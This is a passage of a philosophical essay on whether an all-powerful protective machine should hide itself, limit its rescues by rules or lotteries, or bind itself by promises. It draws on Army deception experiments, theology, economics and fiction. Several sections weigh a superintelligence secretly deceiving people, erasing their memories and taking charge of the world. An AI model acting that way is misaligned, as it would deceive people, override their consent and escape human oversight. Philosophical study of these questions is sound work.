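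Ten of the 29 men in this group ran away. None of the 40 men in two comparison groups, who had the same repair to do without the explosions, ran away. If the explosions had made no difference, the chance that all ten runners would be in the threatened group would be about 6 in 100,000. Among the men who stayed, repair times varied more than in the comparison groups on three of four measures, but the averages did not differ. Their ratings of how they felt were not reliably worse either. Berkun and colleagues had left out ten men, three of them from the threatened group, who said they had seen through the situation.

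In another emergency, a trainee connected some wires and threw a switch, and a charge exploded in the canyon below. A recorded voice told him that a man was badly hurt, asked whether he had done the wiring correctly and ordered him to phone for help. The phone was dead. These 28 men were on average the slowest group on three of the four repair tasks, and they reported far more stress than the others. Blood tests showed a fall in a type of white cell in 15 of 16 men, which the researchers took as a sign of stress. Many blamed themselves for the injury. When a psychologist told them that nobody was hurt, most were visibly relieved and became exhilarated.

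Berkun, Bialek and colleagues (1962), in *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man*, argue that research on performance in combat must make people accept a simulated threat as genuine. Berkun (1964), in *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*, compares three emergencies, including a flight that seemed about to crash-land. Trainees under threat performed significantly worse than men who did the same tasks for ordinary reasons, but more experienced soldiers coped better with the threat.

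These results count against the idea that belief in danger keeps people at their best. The men feared a danger that didn't exist, and their fear made them worse at the task that was supposed to save them. The comparison is limited, because a climber's steady caution over many years is different from an hour of terror with an unfamiliar radio. In a later report from the same project, *A Conceptual Model of Behavior Under Stress, With Implications for Combat Training*, Kern (1966) proposed that soldiers gain confidence by practising a skill and seeing that it works. He thought that very realistic signs of injury tend to build up despair, so trainers should tone them down where possible. He offered this as a theory still to be tested, and included plans for testing it.

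None of the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers thought that asking them would spoil the surprise, and that volunteers would not be typical soldiers. They chose men in the Army's two highest categories of mental and physical fitness and monitored them throughout, with medical help close by. A psychologist explained the deception to each man as soon as it ended, and interviewers saw him again a week or two later. The researchers reported no lasting harm and said the men were glad to have taken part, but recruits may not have felt free to say otherwise to people working for the Army. According to io9's *How Well Would You Fill Out Forms During a Plane Crash?*, men from the staged flight wrote warnings on the airsickness bags for later passengers. This is only an anecdote, and io9 dates the flight to the 1960s, although Berkun's team had already described it in 1959.

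The deception lasted about an hour, and the researchers relied on the explanation afterwards to undo the harm. A hidden protector can't give people that explanation without revealing itself.

### Perceived risk in adventure education

Instructors who take students climbing or onto high ropes courses also want them to feel more danger than they face. *Risk Management in Outdoor and Adventure Programs*, a textbook by Aram Attarian, warns that too little risk bores people and too much can hurt them, and advises instructors to reduce real risks while keeping perceived risks high. An undated leaflet, *Is Experiential Education… …Safe—Risk Free?*, calls perceived risk essential to human growth. In the earlier formulas, these instructors want p(1 − r), the danger a student faces, to be low and p(1 − q), the danger she believes she faces, to be high. A hidden protector is the extreme case of this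 policy, because the real danger can fall to zero while the believed danger stays at p.

Often, though, the instructor deceives nobody. A student forty feet up can see her harness and knows what it does, and she may be terrified anyway, as Darwin was in front of the puff adder. The thesis *Performing When It Matters* reports that a virtual drop reliably caused stress in military research, although a more elaborate combat simulation did not. But if the instructor hints that a new rope is old, he is deceiving her. The phrase "keeping perceived risk high" could describe either case, which obscures the moral difference between them. The leaflet complains that members of the public confuse perceived risk with real risk and come to think the activities dangerous.

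The ethical debate is mostly about the real risk that remains. Hunt (2000), in *Ethical Foundations of Wilderness Risk Management*, argues that whether an organisation may expose people to risk depends on its mission and on their informed consent. Exaggerating a danger undermines that consent just as playing it down does, because a student may refuse something she would have enjoyed, or agree for the sake of a danger that isn't there. Ophea's school guidance, *Real Versus Perceived Risks*, recommends teaching pupils the difference and holds that they can understand it and still feel a sense of adventure.

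Another objection is that instructors cannot separate the two kinds of risk as neatly as they think. *All Risks Are Perceived* takes its title from a claim by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, and warns that calling an activity safe does not make it so, especially when the staff are inexperienced. This is a serious problem for human instructors, whose ropes and judgement can fail, but much less of one for an all-powerful machine, which can be confident that r is 1. The machine therefore has better grounds than any instructor for believing its students are safe, and less excuse for letting them think otherwise.

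### Agreeing to be deceived

Suppose a climber asks the machine to catch her if she falls and to make her forget that she asked. She agreed to the plan, so it may pass Kant's test, and she has already accepted the excuse that Bok would want the machine to offer. Yudkowsky's reply is also somewhat weaker here, because she chose this arrangement for her own life.

The plan works only if the climber forgets agreeing to it. Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman suggested in 2005 that placebo researchers should warn participants in advance that they will be misled, without saying how. Such a warning can work when the researchers are hiding a detail, but on the cliff it would give away the secret. If signing an agreement leaves the climber 90% sure that the machine will catch her (q = 0.9), the danger she believes she faces drops from 2% to 0.2%.

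Somebody has to decide for those who can't consent, such as young children, and for those who refuse. Even if each adult in a town of a thousand has an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A resident who refuses has already learned about the machine from being asked. The machine could erase her memory of the conversation, which would wrong her in the same way she objected to. It could trust her to say nothing while her neighbours take risks they believe could kill them. Or it could offer her a home somewhere else, which is fairer but gives her little choice if her husband has agreed and her mother is too ill to move.

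A century later, nobody who made the agreement is likely to be alive. Parents can make many decisions for a child, but their authority ends when she grows up. The machine could say that she would have agreed, but Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. To get actual consent, the machine would have to tell each person the truth privately when she came of age, let her choose, and erase the conversation if she agreed to the deception. Even then, it would have deceived her without her consent until that day. This resembles the father's case if the deception is mild and ends when she comes of age, but it is harder to defend if she spent her childhood terrified of the cliff.

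Consent can remain valid after a person forgets giving it. A patient who has a sedative before a minor operation may not remember agreeing to the operation, and nobody thinks the surgeon has assaulted her. But the operation is soon over, and she can look up the consent form she signed. The climber's agreement lasts for years, and although people can usually withdraw from an agreement like that, she can't because she doesn't know about it.

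The machine could restore her memory every ten years and ask again for her consent. But suppose that between reviews she runs into a burning house to save her daughter and loses a hand, a loss that the rescue policy doesn't cover. At the next review she learns that the machine would have saved the girl anyway, so she gave up her hand for nothing. She may still be proud of what she did, or she may be furious that the machine let her do it. To respect her consent, the machine would have to tell her the truth as soon as it could foresee that she would want to know, without waiting for the next review.

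If that rule is in place and everyone involved is an adult who has agreed, hiding the protector no longer clearly wrongs anyone, so premise 4 is too strong. This exception fits a small community of volunteers much better than a whole world, where many people would never agree and the machine could not ask them without revealing itself.

### A God who stays out of sight

Philosophers of religion have asked why God, if there is one, is not more obvious. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), Hick's answer was "epistemic distance", a distance in knowledge between people and God. In his view, God has put people in an ambiguous world, where they can live as if there were no God, so that they can come to faith by their own choice. Hick thought nobody could respond freely to God's presence if it were as plain as a mountain's.

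In *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993), the Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg argues for atheism from God's hiddenness. He reasons that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. Such a relationship requires believing that God exists, so God would make sure that everyone who wasn't resisting had grounds to believe. Yet some people fail to believe through no fault of their own, so Schellenberg concludes that there is no perfectly loving God. He doesn't think God would need to hide to keep people free, because believers are still tempted and still do wrong.

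Neither Schellenberg's argument nor Hick's fits the machine well. Schellenberg's depends on a God whose love seeks a relationship, and a protector could want people to be safe without wanting to know them. As for Hick's, knowing that God exists might overwhelm a person because God is her creator and judge. A machine that catches climbers and asks nothing of them would not put her under the same pressure.

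The largest difference is that Hick's God, though hidden, does not secretly catch people who fall off cliffs, so a climber who thinks a fall would kill her is right. Hick did believe that God would eventually bring everyone to salvation, including those who die on cliffs. In that sense his God also rules out the worst loss of all without making this obvious, which makes the parallel closer than it first looks. But the deaths along the way are still real. A climber who came to believe in Hick's God would have no reason to change her estimate of the danger, but if she discovered the machine, she would learn that her estimate had been wrong on every climb.

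## Fixed rules, partial rescue and rescue by chance

A protector could leave some danger on the cliff without hiding, by publishing a rescue policy that lists the falls it will not catch. A climber who read the policy would know how much danger she faced, and nobody would have deceived her. According to premise 5, no such arrangement is good enough unless it amounts to a binding promise not to rescue. The possible arrangements are rules that work like laws of nature, a limit on the size of loss the machine prevents, a lottery, and revival after death.

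### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky came to fixed rules by thinking about courts. In *Free to Optimize* he recalls finding it absurd that judges must follow precedent, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones, and engineers don't treat old designs as binding. He changed his mind when he learned that people who sign contracts need to know how a court will treat them, and that predictable law lets them plan their own futures. A commenter added that precedent also guards against sympathy. A good person who drives carelessly and hits a loathsome but blameless one should pay, but a judge thinking only of that case may not want to make her. The machine might likewise want to make an exception for a likeable climber who fell.

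Yudkowsky then applied the idea to superintelligence. He argued that people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. People learn how gravity works and use it. A superintelligence could therefore give people a world with nicer rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. One reader compared this to unemployment pay, saying he would rather get a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide what each person deserves.

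Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already recommended a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time. The rules would appear to people as behaviours of nature rather than as regulations. His example of an existing rule he would replace was that people grow old, weaken and die. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when no longer needed. He didn't want programmers to build this vision into a machine, because he thought the choice belonged to humanity. Robin Hanson, the economist he was debating, replied that many people would still see the attempt to put such a machine in charge as an act of war.

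Suppose the machine alters the ground so that falls from below 20 metres never kill, while higher falls work as they do now. A fall from 15 metres can't kill the climber, but she knows that one from 30 metres can. Whether she lives depends on how high she goes and how well she holds on, which is the kind of influence Yudkowsky wanted people to have. But a rule that softened every landing from any height would be just as stable and would remove the danger of dying from a fall. Stable rules make the world predictable, but how dangerous it is depends on what they cover. One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to plug "the most important holes", including accidental death, illness and asteroids. Under his rules, a climber might still fail to reach the top but would have little else to fear.

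Another commenter doubted that better rules could be simple. People want improvements in things they care about, such as injury or fairness, which have no simple description in terms of matter and force. The rules might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. To apply even a short rule like "Nobody dies by accident", the machine would have to distinguish a slip from a deliberate jump, and a climber who had accepted the risk from one whose friend had pushed her. The commenter feared that people would end up in a world run by an alien mind only somewhat friendlier than nature. He thought it might be better if such a mind at least seemed like a person, because people are good at reasoning about other people.

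Yudkowsky answered that judges reason in complicated ways too, yet people can predict them by thinking along similar lines. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism are much simpler in the technical sense that a shorter computer program could state them, but most people find judges easier to follow. He added that the rules could be understandable even if the process that produced them was not.

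This is a good answer to the worry about an alien mind, but rules people can understand may still be cruder than those they would want. Yudkowsky thought modern legal systems were badly lacking in clarity, and suggested that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. A reader objected that law can be unambiguous or easy to read, but not both. The 20-metre rule is both, and under it a six-year-old who follows her kite to 21 metres may die. An exception for children would need an age limit, and then people would ask about adults who can't judge heights.

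If the machine has really vanished, people can't ask it for exceptions, but they also can't ask it to correct a bad rule. If it is still there and able to act, it chooses to allow every death from a fall of more than 20 metres, and the rule commits it to keep allowing them.

### Rescue and the order of nature

Some theologians have argued that constant rescue would leave no stable rules. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), C. S. Lewis imagined a world where God corrected every misuse of free will, so that a wooden beam went as soft as grass when someone swung it as a weapon. He thought freedom would be empty in such a world. He drew a comparison with chess, where a player can give up a castle or let her opponent take back a careless move, but there would be no game if she always allowed whatever suited her opponent. Lewis believed in miracles, but he held that they must be extremely rare if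 people are to share a stable world.

Hick made a similar point about his imagined world in which falling climbers float. Gravity would operate only some of the time, and objects would be hard or soft as needed, so scientists would have no lasting structure to investigate. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed the argument in 1991. He suggested that, for all anyone knows, every world with creatures like us either contains suffering comparable to ours or is massively irregular, with its laws constantly failing. He also suggested that such irregularity might be at least as bad a defect as the suffering. He claimed only that nobody could show these suggestions to be false, which he thought was enough to block an argument from suffering to atheism.

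David Hume anticipated both the argument and a reply to it in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His character Philo concedes that nobody could plan a life if God ran everything by individual decisions, but he argues that a few secret interventions would do much good. A fleet on a worthy mission could always meet a fair wind, and a small change to the infant Caligula's brain might have made him a good emperor. People can't predict the wind anyway, so they would lose nothing they now rely on.

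The same reply applies to falls. The World Health Organization has estimated that about 684,000 people die from falls each year. If a protector saved one more of them, physicists would not have to revise their theories. Van Inwagen later answered, in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), that there may be no smallest number of horrors that would serve God's purpose. Wherever God draws the line, saving one more person would make no difference to the plan. That is true of each person beyond the line, but saving all of them would make a large difference. This explains why a line might have to be arbitrary, but whether there should be one depends on how good the purpose is.

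Unlike Lewis's God, the machine on the cliff doesn't need miracles. If it catches a climber in a net, she still accelerates on the way down as physics predicts. A rescuer who makes no exceptions also adds a regularity to the world. "Nobody who falls here dies" is as easy to learn as "unsupported things fall". Hick's complaint is fair against a rescuer who saves some people and not others for reasons nobody can discover. But a protector that cared only about keeping the world predictable could do that well by catching everyone.

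Lewis's point about freedom is harder to answer. If every weapon went soft, nobody could choose to hurt anyone, even if the softening were predictable. But the climber isn't trying to hurt anyone, so this doesn't justify the machine letting her fall.

### Preventing only extinction

If the machine has to draw a line, it could prevent human extinction and nothing smaller. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to think this line is less arbitrary than most. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. A protector that agreed with him could prevent the loss it considered worst and still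 leave smaller dangers real.

A protector that prevents only extinction would barely change the climber's risk. Suppose her chance of dying this year is 1%, which includes a 0.01% chance that everybody dies. The protector lowers her risk to 0.99%. She has almost as much reason to look after herself as before, so the policy creates little moral hazard for her, although governments might gamble more with weapons or pathogens if they knew that humanity would survive. The policy also takes something away from people who work to prevent extinction, such as an engineer who spends her life learning to deflect the largest asteroids, because the protector would do that work anyway.

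The policy is easy to announce, but people couldn't easily predict when the machine would act. A plague might kill half of humanity before it was clear whether anyone would survive. If the machine waits until the last moment, it may let billions of people die and then save a few thousand. If it acts whenever the chance of extinction reaches 1%, as many as 99 in 100 of the disasters it stops would have left survivors, so it protects people from much more than extinction.

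People would also press the protector to do more. Once it had turned aside an asteroid that would have killed everyone, the residents of a city in the path of a smaller one would ask for the same help, and it couldn't refuse on the grounds that the smaller asteroid was harder to move.

Tegmark's Gatekeeper interferes only to prevent a second superintelligence, however serious other dangers are. In Conn's summary, its world is full of cyborgs and helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, but technological progress has permanently stalled. The Gatekeeper's goal would not lead it to stop an asteroid, even one that would kill everyone. A protector that acts only to prevent extinction would stop that asteroid and leave inventors alone unless they threatened the whole species. People under the Gatekeeper therefore face more danger than people under such a protector, and have fewer ways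 to reduce it.

Still, the Gatekeeper has an advantage for anyone who wants danger to last. It prevents any other machine from ever becoming powerful enough to catch every climber, and it has no reason to catch them itself, because its designers never gave it the aim of keeping people safe. But that means it isn't really a protector. It has the power to rescue people but not the willingness, and the problem on the cliff arises when a protector has both.

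### Drawing lots

A lottery limits rescue without regard to who falls or how much anyone would lose. Suppose the machine announces that it will catch half of all deadly falls. It makes a fair draw each time someone slips, so r is 0.5, and anyone can check the record of draws afterwards. On the 2% cliff the residual danger is

0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01,

or 1%. The climber knows the odds but can't know the result, so she believes she faces a 1% danger and she is right. The danger is real on Pritchard's account as well, since one wet hold and one unlucky draw would kill her.

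The lottery may also change how she climbs. In the earlier model, taking care is a burden of 10 units a climb and reduces her expected loss by 15 when nobody is there to help. Under the lottery it reduces that loss by only 7.5, so she stops taking care. If she counts death as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the reduction is 75 even under the lottery, and she keeps testing her holds.

| Loss if she dies | Rescuer | Does she take care? | Deaths per 1,000 climbs |
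|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | Yes | 5 |
| 1,000 | Lottery, r = 0.5 | No | 10 |
| 10,000 | None | Yes | 5 |
| 10,000 | Lottery, r = 0.5 | Yes | 2.5 |

The same lottery can therefore double the number of deaths or halve it. The machine could avoid the increase by making losing draws rare. If only one draw in ten thousand were a losing one, even a careless climber's chance of death would be two in a million. Most climbers would probably ignore a risk that small, but occasionally someone would still die because of a draw the machine did not need to hold.

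Suppose Anna and Ben both fall from 45 metres, and Anna wins her draw while Ben loses his. The machine could catch Ben with almost no effort. He was no more careless than Anna, and his life is no less worth saving. The British philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery can be fair when several people have equal claims to something and there isn't enough for all of them. Doctors with one kidney and two patients can give this reason to the patient who loses. It doesn't apply to Ben, because the machine could have caught both him and Anna. Ben's sister may accept that the draw was honest and still object that there was no need for one.

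Holding the draw earlier wouldn't remove the difficulty. If the machine published the results each morning, the winners would know they were safe and the losers could stay at home. If it kept the results secret, the losers would climb, and it would still have to watch them fall.

The machine's best answer to Ben's sister is that if it catches Ben, other climbers will expect it to catch the next loser too. If they come to think there is an 80% chance that it will relent after a losing draw, their expected chance of rescue, q, becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, and the danger they believe they face drops from 1% to 0.2%. To keep both the actual danger and the danger they perceive at 1%, the machine has to let Ben die, and a benevolent agent may find it hard to keep a promise to do that.

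Central banks have tried something like a lottery with secret odds. Under "constructive ambiguity", a central bank doesn't say in advance which failing banks it would save, hoping that all of them will be careful. The economist Xavier Freixas defended a version of this in 1999, arguing that because rescues are expensive, a central bank may do best to save only some of the banks that qualify, chosen unpredictably. But he also concluded that it should save a bank whose failure would do society too much harm. Both conclusions count against ambiguity on the cliff, where a rescue takes almost no effort and someone would die without it.

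Ambiguity has also been hard to maintain. After the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, a senior regulator told Congress that it would not let the country's eleven largest banks fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that shares in the banks thought to be covered rose on the news, while shares in banks left off the list fell. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. That September it let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the next day it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Officials said they had no legal authority to save Lehman, so they may not have been deliberately trying to keep other firms guessing. But the panic around Lehman's failure made it much harder to refuse to rescue another firm.

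Even if a central bank can keep its secret, the climber would have reason to object to this policy. Under an announced lottery she can work out her danger, but if the machine hides the odds of rescue, she has to guess them. If she guesses too high, she may be careless on a cliff where few people are saved, and if she guesses too low, she may avoid a cliff where she would have been almost safe.

### Death contracts and stored minds

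The machine could let a falling climber die and then revive her, rather than refuse to rescue her. If revival always works, her chance of permanent death is zero, but she may still suffer during the fall and lose her memories of anything that happened after her last stored copy was made.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, Prime Intellect has made everyone immortal, and people have made a sport of dying. Caroline Hubert, who is 690 years old, is the champion of the "Death Jockeys", who compete to die in the most inventive ways. According to the book's introduction, Prime Intellect's creator, Lawrence, ruled that it could not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm, but he did not realise how much harm it would be able to perceive.

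They do this under a Death Contract, which despite its name doesn't let the player die. In Williams's first chapter, Caroline asks for a standard twelve-hour contract and jumps into a pit designed by a younger player, Timothy. The machine stops responding to her, so she can't call for help. The contract ends after twelve hours, when Timothy cancels it, or when she is about to die. She breaks a leg and loses several fingers, then deliberately beheads herself on an invisible wire. The machine intervenes while she is still conscious, and she is standing beside the pit again, unhurt. In the formula, r is 0 for injuries and 1 for death.

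Caroline is the only person who has really died since the machine took over. She had infected herself with rabies, and the machine took fifty-six hours to realise that it couldn't repair her nerves and to restore her. Her admirers are impressed by the episode because she did not survive it. The machine then banned further experiments of that sort.

Timothy protests that their sport is just a game, and Caroline replies that this is the problem. Before the machine took over, she was 106 years old and dying of cancer in a nursing home, in great pain and with no idea that anything would save her. To her, death means that, not what happens in Timothy's pit. She makes a good case for premise 3, but because she is fictional, her view is evidence only of what the novel's author found plausible.

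In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams supports her with an observation from his time in casinos. He sat with expert card counters who could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour, because they knew they would come out ahead in the end. Late in the novel, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again. Williams comments that another day of life becomes worth working for because it isn't guaranteed. But he also suggests that they might wake up in an unwritten next chapter and find that Prime Intellect had been working all along on how to keep people happy. If so, they owe their new reason to live to a hidden protector, and may never have been in danger.

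In Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), people on an artificial world called Masaq' go rafting on a river of lava. The Hub, the Mind that runs the place, looks after them and could move them to safety in an instant. People can also store a copy of their personality and wake up in a new body if they die. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, describes two alien residents who keep wondering whether a simulation would be any different, whether rafting with a stored copy is cheating, and whether rafting without one is a childish waste of a life.

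A stored copy works as a second layer of protection. If b is the chance that revival works, then

danger of permanent death = p(1 − r)(1 − b).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%, the Hub rescues nine people in ten, and revival from a copy works 99 times in a hundred. The danger is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01, or two in 100,000. For a person who refuses a copy, it is 0.2%, a hundred times greater, even though the Hub's policy is the same.

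The copy doesn't prevent the burns. A woman whose copy was made that morning would also wake up with no memory of the ride. And if the revived woman is only a new person with the old one's memories, as some philosophers would say, the copy doesn't save the woman who died, though it may comfort her friends. On that view b is always zero, and having a copy while rafting is no more cheating than having life insurance.

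Rafting without a copy has an important advantage over the lottery, because each person decides how much danger to accept. Someone who wants to be safe can keep a copy and raft beside someone who doesn't. But the person who refuses a copy has to trust the Mind not to store one secretly or rescue her anyway, since she would have no way to check. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, notes that citizens can tell the Minds to leave them alone, and that the Minds appear to do so, at least temporarily.

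The novel's plot gives her some reason for doubt. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* recounts how a visitor comes to Masaq' to destroy the Hub, which would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants in the chaos that followed. The Hub knows of the plan and has already made sure that nobody else will die. Another citizen discovers the plot and sets out to save everyone, but dies early in his journey. Although his society has famously powerful protectors, he gives his life for a rescue that nobody needs because he doesn't know what the Hub has already done.

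### Purposes that exclude help

People could also limit the machine's part in their lives by choosing goals that it can't achieve for them. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that people in a solved world, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", could still adopt artificial purposes, as players of a game do, and could make doing without machine help part of the goal. Other purposes might come from tradition or from other people's wishes. For example, a daughter may want her father to make the speech at her wedding, and a machine couldn't fulfil that wish by making a better one.

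Bostrom draws on *The Grasshopper* (1978) by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Similarly, a climber can aim to reach the top by her own strength. She can fail at this, and however powerful the machine is, it can't prevent her failure by lifting her to the top, because a climb on which it carried her wouldn't count. This limit is logical, like the contradictions that Aquinas placed outside omnipotence, so it holds without any promise from the machine.

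The climber can count a climb as a failure if the machine catches her, but that rule doesn't restore the risk of death. If her goal is to climb where a slip would kill her, the machine's readiness to catch her defeats that goal before she starts. She can only achieve it if the machine agrees not to rescue her.

Premise 5 is therefore right about the danger of death, at least while a protector remains. Under the 20-metre rule, the limit at extinction and the lottery, the machine promises not to rescue some people it could save. A superintelligence that set up better rules and then vanished would not need to make such a promise, but it would leave people without a protector.

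## Whether an all-powerful protector can bind itself

Suppose the climber asks the machine to leave her cliff alone, and it agrees. The cliff becomes an exempt domain, where a slip can kill her as long as the machine keeps its promise. But according to premise 6, the promise can't bind the machine. This could mean that it is contradictory for an all-powerful agent to be bound by a promise, or only that nothing would stop such an agent from changing its mind while she falls.

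### Hobbes, Mackie and the sovereign parliament

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state. He can repeal any law that troubles him, so he was already free of it. Hobbes bases this on a general principle that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

However, the machine makes its promise to the climber. If a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat, only the neighbour can release him from the promise. The machine could owe the climber its restraint in the same way, and it would wrong her by breaking its word. But Hobbes also wrote that covenants without the sword are only words, and no one can enforce the machine's obligation.

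The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie posed a paradox in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) by asking whether an omnipotent being could make rules that then bound it. If it could, it would be unable to break the rules once it had made them, and would no longer be omnipotent. If it couldn't, there would already be something it couldn't do, so it wouldn't be omnipotent.

Mackie found the same difficulty in a sovereign parliament. He asked whether the British Parliament could pass a law against nationalising the banks and also forbid every later parliament to repeal it. He answered by separating unlimited authority over what people do from unlimited authority over law-making itself. A parliament with the second kind of authority can limit its successors, so no lasting institution can have both kinds at all times. Similarly, a god might once have had unlimited power to decide what powers things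 would have, and used that power to give up some of its own permanently.

His other example was whether the Parliament that ruled Australia in 1899 could pass laws that ended its rule there by 1933. Parliament did give up its power over Australia, in stages between 1931 and 1986. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning said that Parliament could in theory take back such a grant of independence, but nobody could imagine it doing so. Parliament could bind itself because it had handed power to Australia's own courts and government, which would have ignored a repeal.

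The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about the puzzle of the stone too heavy for its maker to lift. It is possible to make such a stone, and possible to lift a stone one has just made, but nobody can do the first and then immediately do the second. Similarly, it is possible to make an unbreakable promise, and possible to break a promise one has just made, but not to do the first and then immediately the second.

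The paradox doesn't apply to the machine on the cliff, because the machine is very powerful but not all-powerful. Mackie points out that a human mechanic can build a machine he can't control. If the protector did something similar, it would lose some power, which involves no contradiction. It could even lose its power over one cliff and keep it everywhere else. In practice, though, an agent able to overcome almost any obstacle could probably overcome one it had built, and it would have a very good reason to try whenever someone fell.

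### The flood plain

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but its maker does better by abandoning it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else. But they know it will, so they build the houses, and then the army's engineers build the dams.

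The two economists use "consistent" in a way that can confuse readers. They call a policy consistent if it makes the best choice at each moment, given what has already happened, and this policy leads the government to build dams. Refusing to build them would work out better, but they call that plan inconsistent because the government would later want to drop it.

A government can make this mistake even if it considers the whole future, knows exactly what its actions will do, and wants only what everyone wants. It decides whether to build the dams after people have built the houses, when it can no longer influence their choice. A superintelligence would be in the same position, so its intelligence alone would not help it.

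Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, it would be most efficient to let everyone use it, but a government that did this would discourage later inventors. Governments generally honour patents, which shows that people can keep to a time-inconsistent plan. They do it through laws and courts that let an inventor sue.

King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, models the flood plain as a game. The payoffs below follow his model, with numbers made up for illustration. Each household has an income of 100, and living on the plain is worth another 5. Without a dam, floods would cut residents' income to 60. A dam would cost every household 20 in tax.

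| | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Households live elsewhere | 100 | 80 |
| Households live on the plain | 65 | 85 |

The households move first. If they stay away, the government builds nothing, because 100 is better than 80. If they settle on the plain, it builds the dam, because 85 is better than 65. A single household that had to pay for the dam would therefore stay away. But when there are many households, no single household can affect the government's decision. If each expects the others to settle, it expects a dam and a tax bill whatever it does, so it settles to get 85 rather than 80. Everyone ends up with 85 instead of 100.

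King's game has a second stable outcome, in which each household expects the others to stay away and nobody settles, but it might be hard to reach. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that compassion leads governments to help flood victims who ignored warnings, and that people learn to watch what policy-makers do and ignore what they say. King notes that a law against building on the plain would solve the problem, and connects this to the Samaritan's dilemma.

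The better outcome depends on dams being expensive. If the tax were 1 instead of 20, households living behind a dam would have 104, more than they could have anywhere else, and the government would have no reason to refuse to build one. A protector whose help uses almost no resources therefore doesn't face the flood-plain problem, unless its help destroys something people want, as it does on the cliff, where some climbers want the danger to be real.

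### The same game on the cliff

Suppose a climb with real danger is worth 30 units to the climber, a climb that the machine guards is worth nothing to her, and her death would be a loss of 1,000 units. For simplicity, assume her chance of a deadly fall is 2% however careful she is. The machine wants whatever is best for her by her own reckoning. It first promises not to catch her, and she climbs. If she falls, it decides whether to keep the promise.

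| Machine's policy | If she doesn't fall | If she falls | Average before the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her die | 30 | −970 | 10 |
| Catch her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the climb, the machine does better by planning to let her die if she falls, since a 98% chance of gaining 30 units and a 2% chance of losing 970 give an expected gain of 10 (0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 970 = 10). Once she is falling, it does better by 970 units if it catches her. She can work this out too, so she will treat the cliff as guarded, and the 10 units that both of them hoped to gain will be lost.

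If catching her also caused a loss, the machine would let her fall only when that loss was above 970 units. Human rescuers sometimes face a loss that large. A helicopter crew that flies into a storm may lose four lives trying to save one, so when a crew says it won't fly in bad weather, climbers believe it without needing a promise.

*Into the Wild* (Villella and Keen, 2014) describes how limited human rescue can be, even when everyone involved wants to save the people in danger. In December 2009, three experienced climbers set out for the summit of Mount Hood in Oregon. They had filled in a form listing their equipment and expected return, and had told their families their route. When they didn't come back, the sheriff's department and volunteers searched for days in difficult weather and found one body. The other two climbers were found seven months later, two feet apart and still roped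 together.

Human rescue also costs money, nearly $5 million in 2008 for the US National Park Service alone. Some states can bill the person rescued, but Villella and Keen report that many public bodies choose not to, on the advice of rescuers. Delays in calling for help make rescues more dangerous and expensive, so even rescuers who would like to discourage careless climbers want those in trouble to call early.

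A climber on Mount Hood can believe she is in danger without believing that anyone would refuse to help her, because bad weather, a small budget or the risk to a crew could prevent a rescue. An all-powerful machine has none of these limits, so its only reason to let her fall would be its promise not to save her. The more easily it could save her, the less likely she is to believe that it will keep that promise.

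### Ropes that the machine could not break

A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents or penalizes a later change of mind. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took his main example from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. When he signals for them to let him go, they tie him tighter. Elster held that a person who binds himself must set up something in the outside world to hold him, so a firm resolution does not count. The ropes hold Ulysses because he isn't strong enough to break them, but an all-powerful protector might be able to break any restraint it could find.

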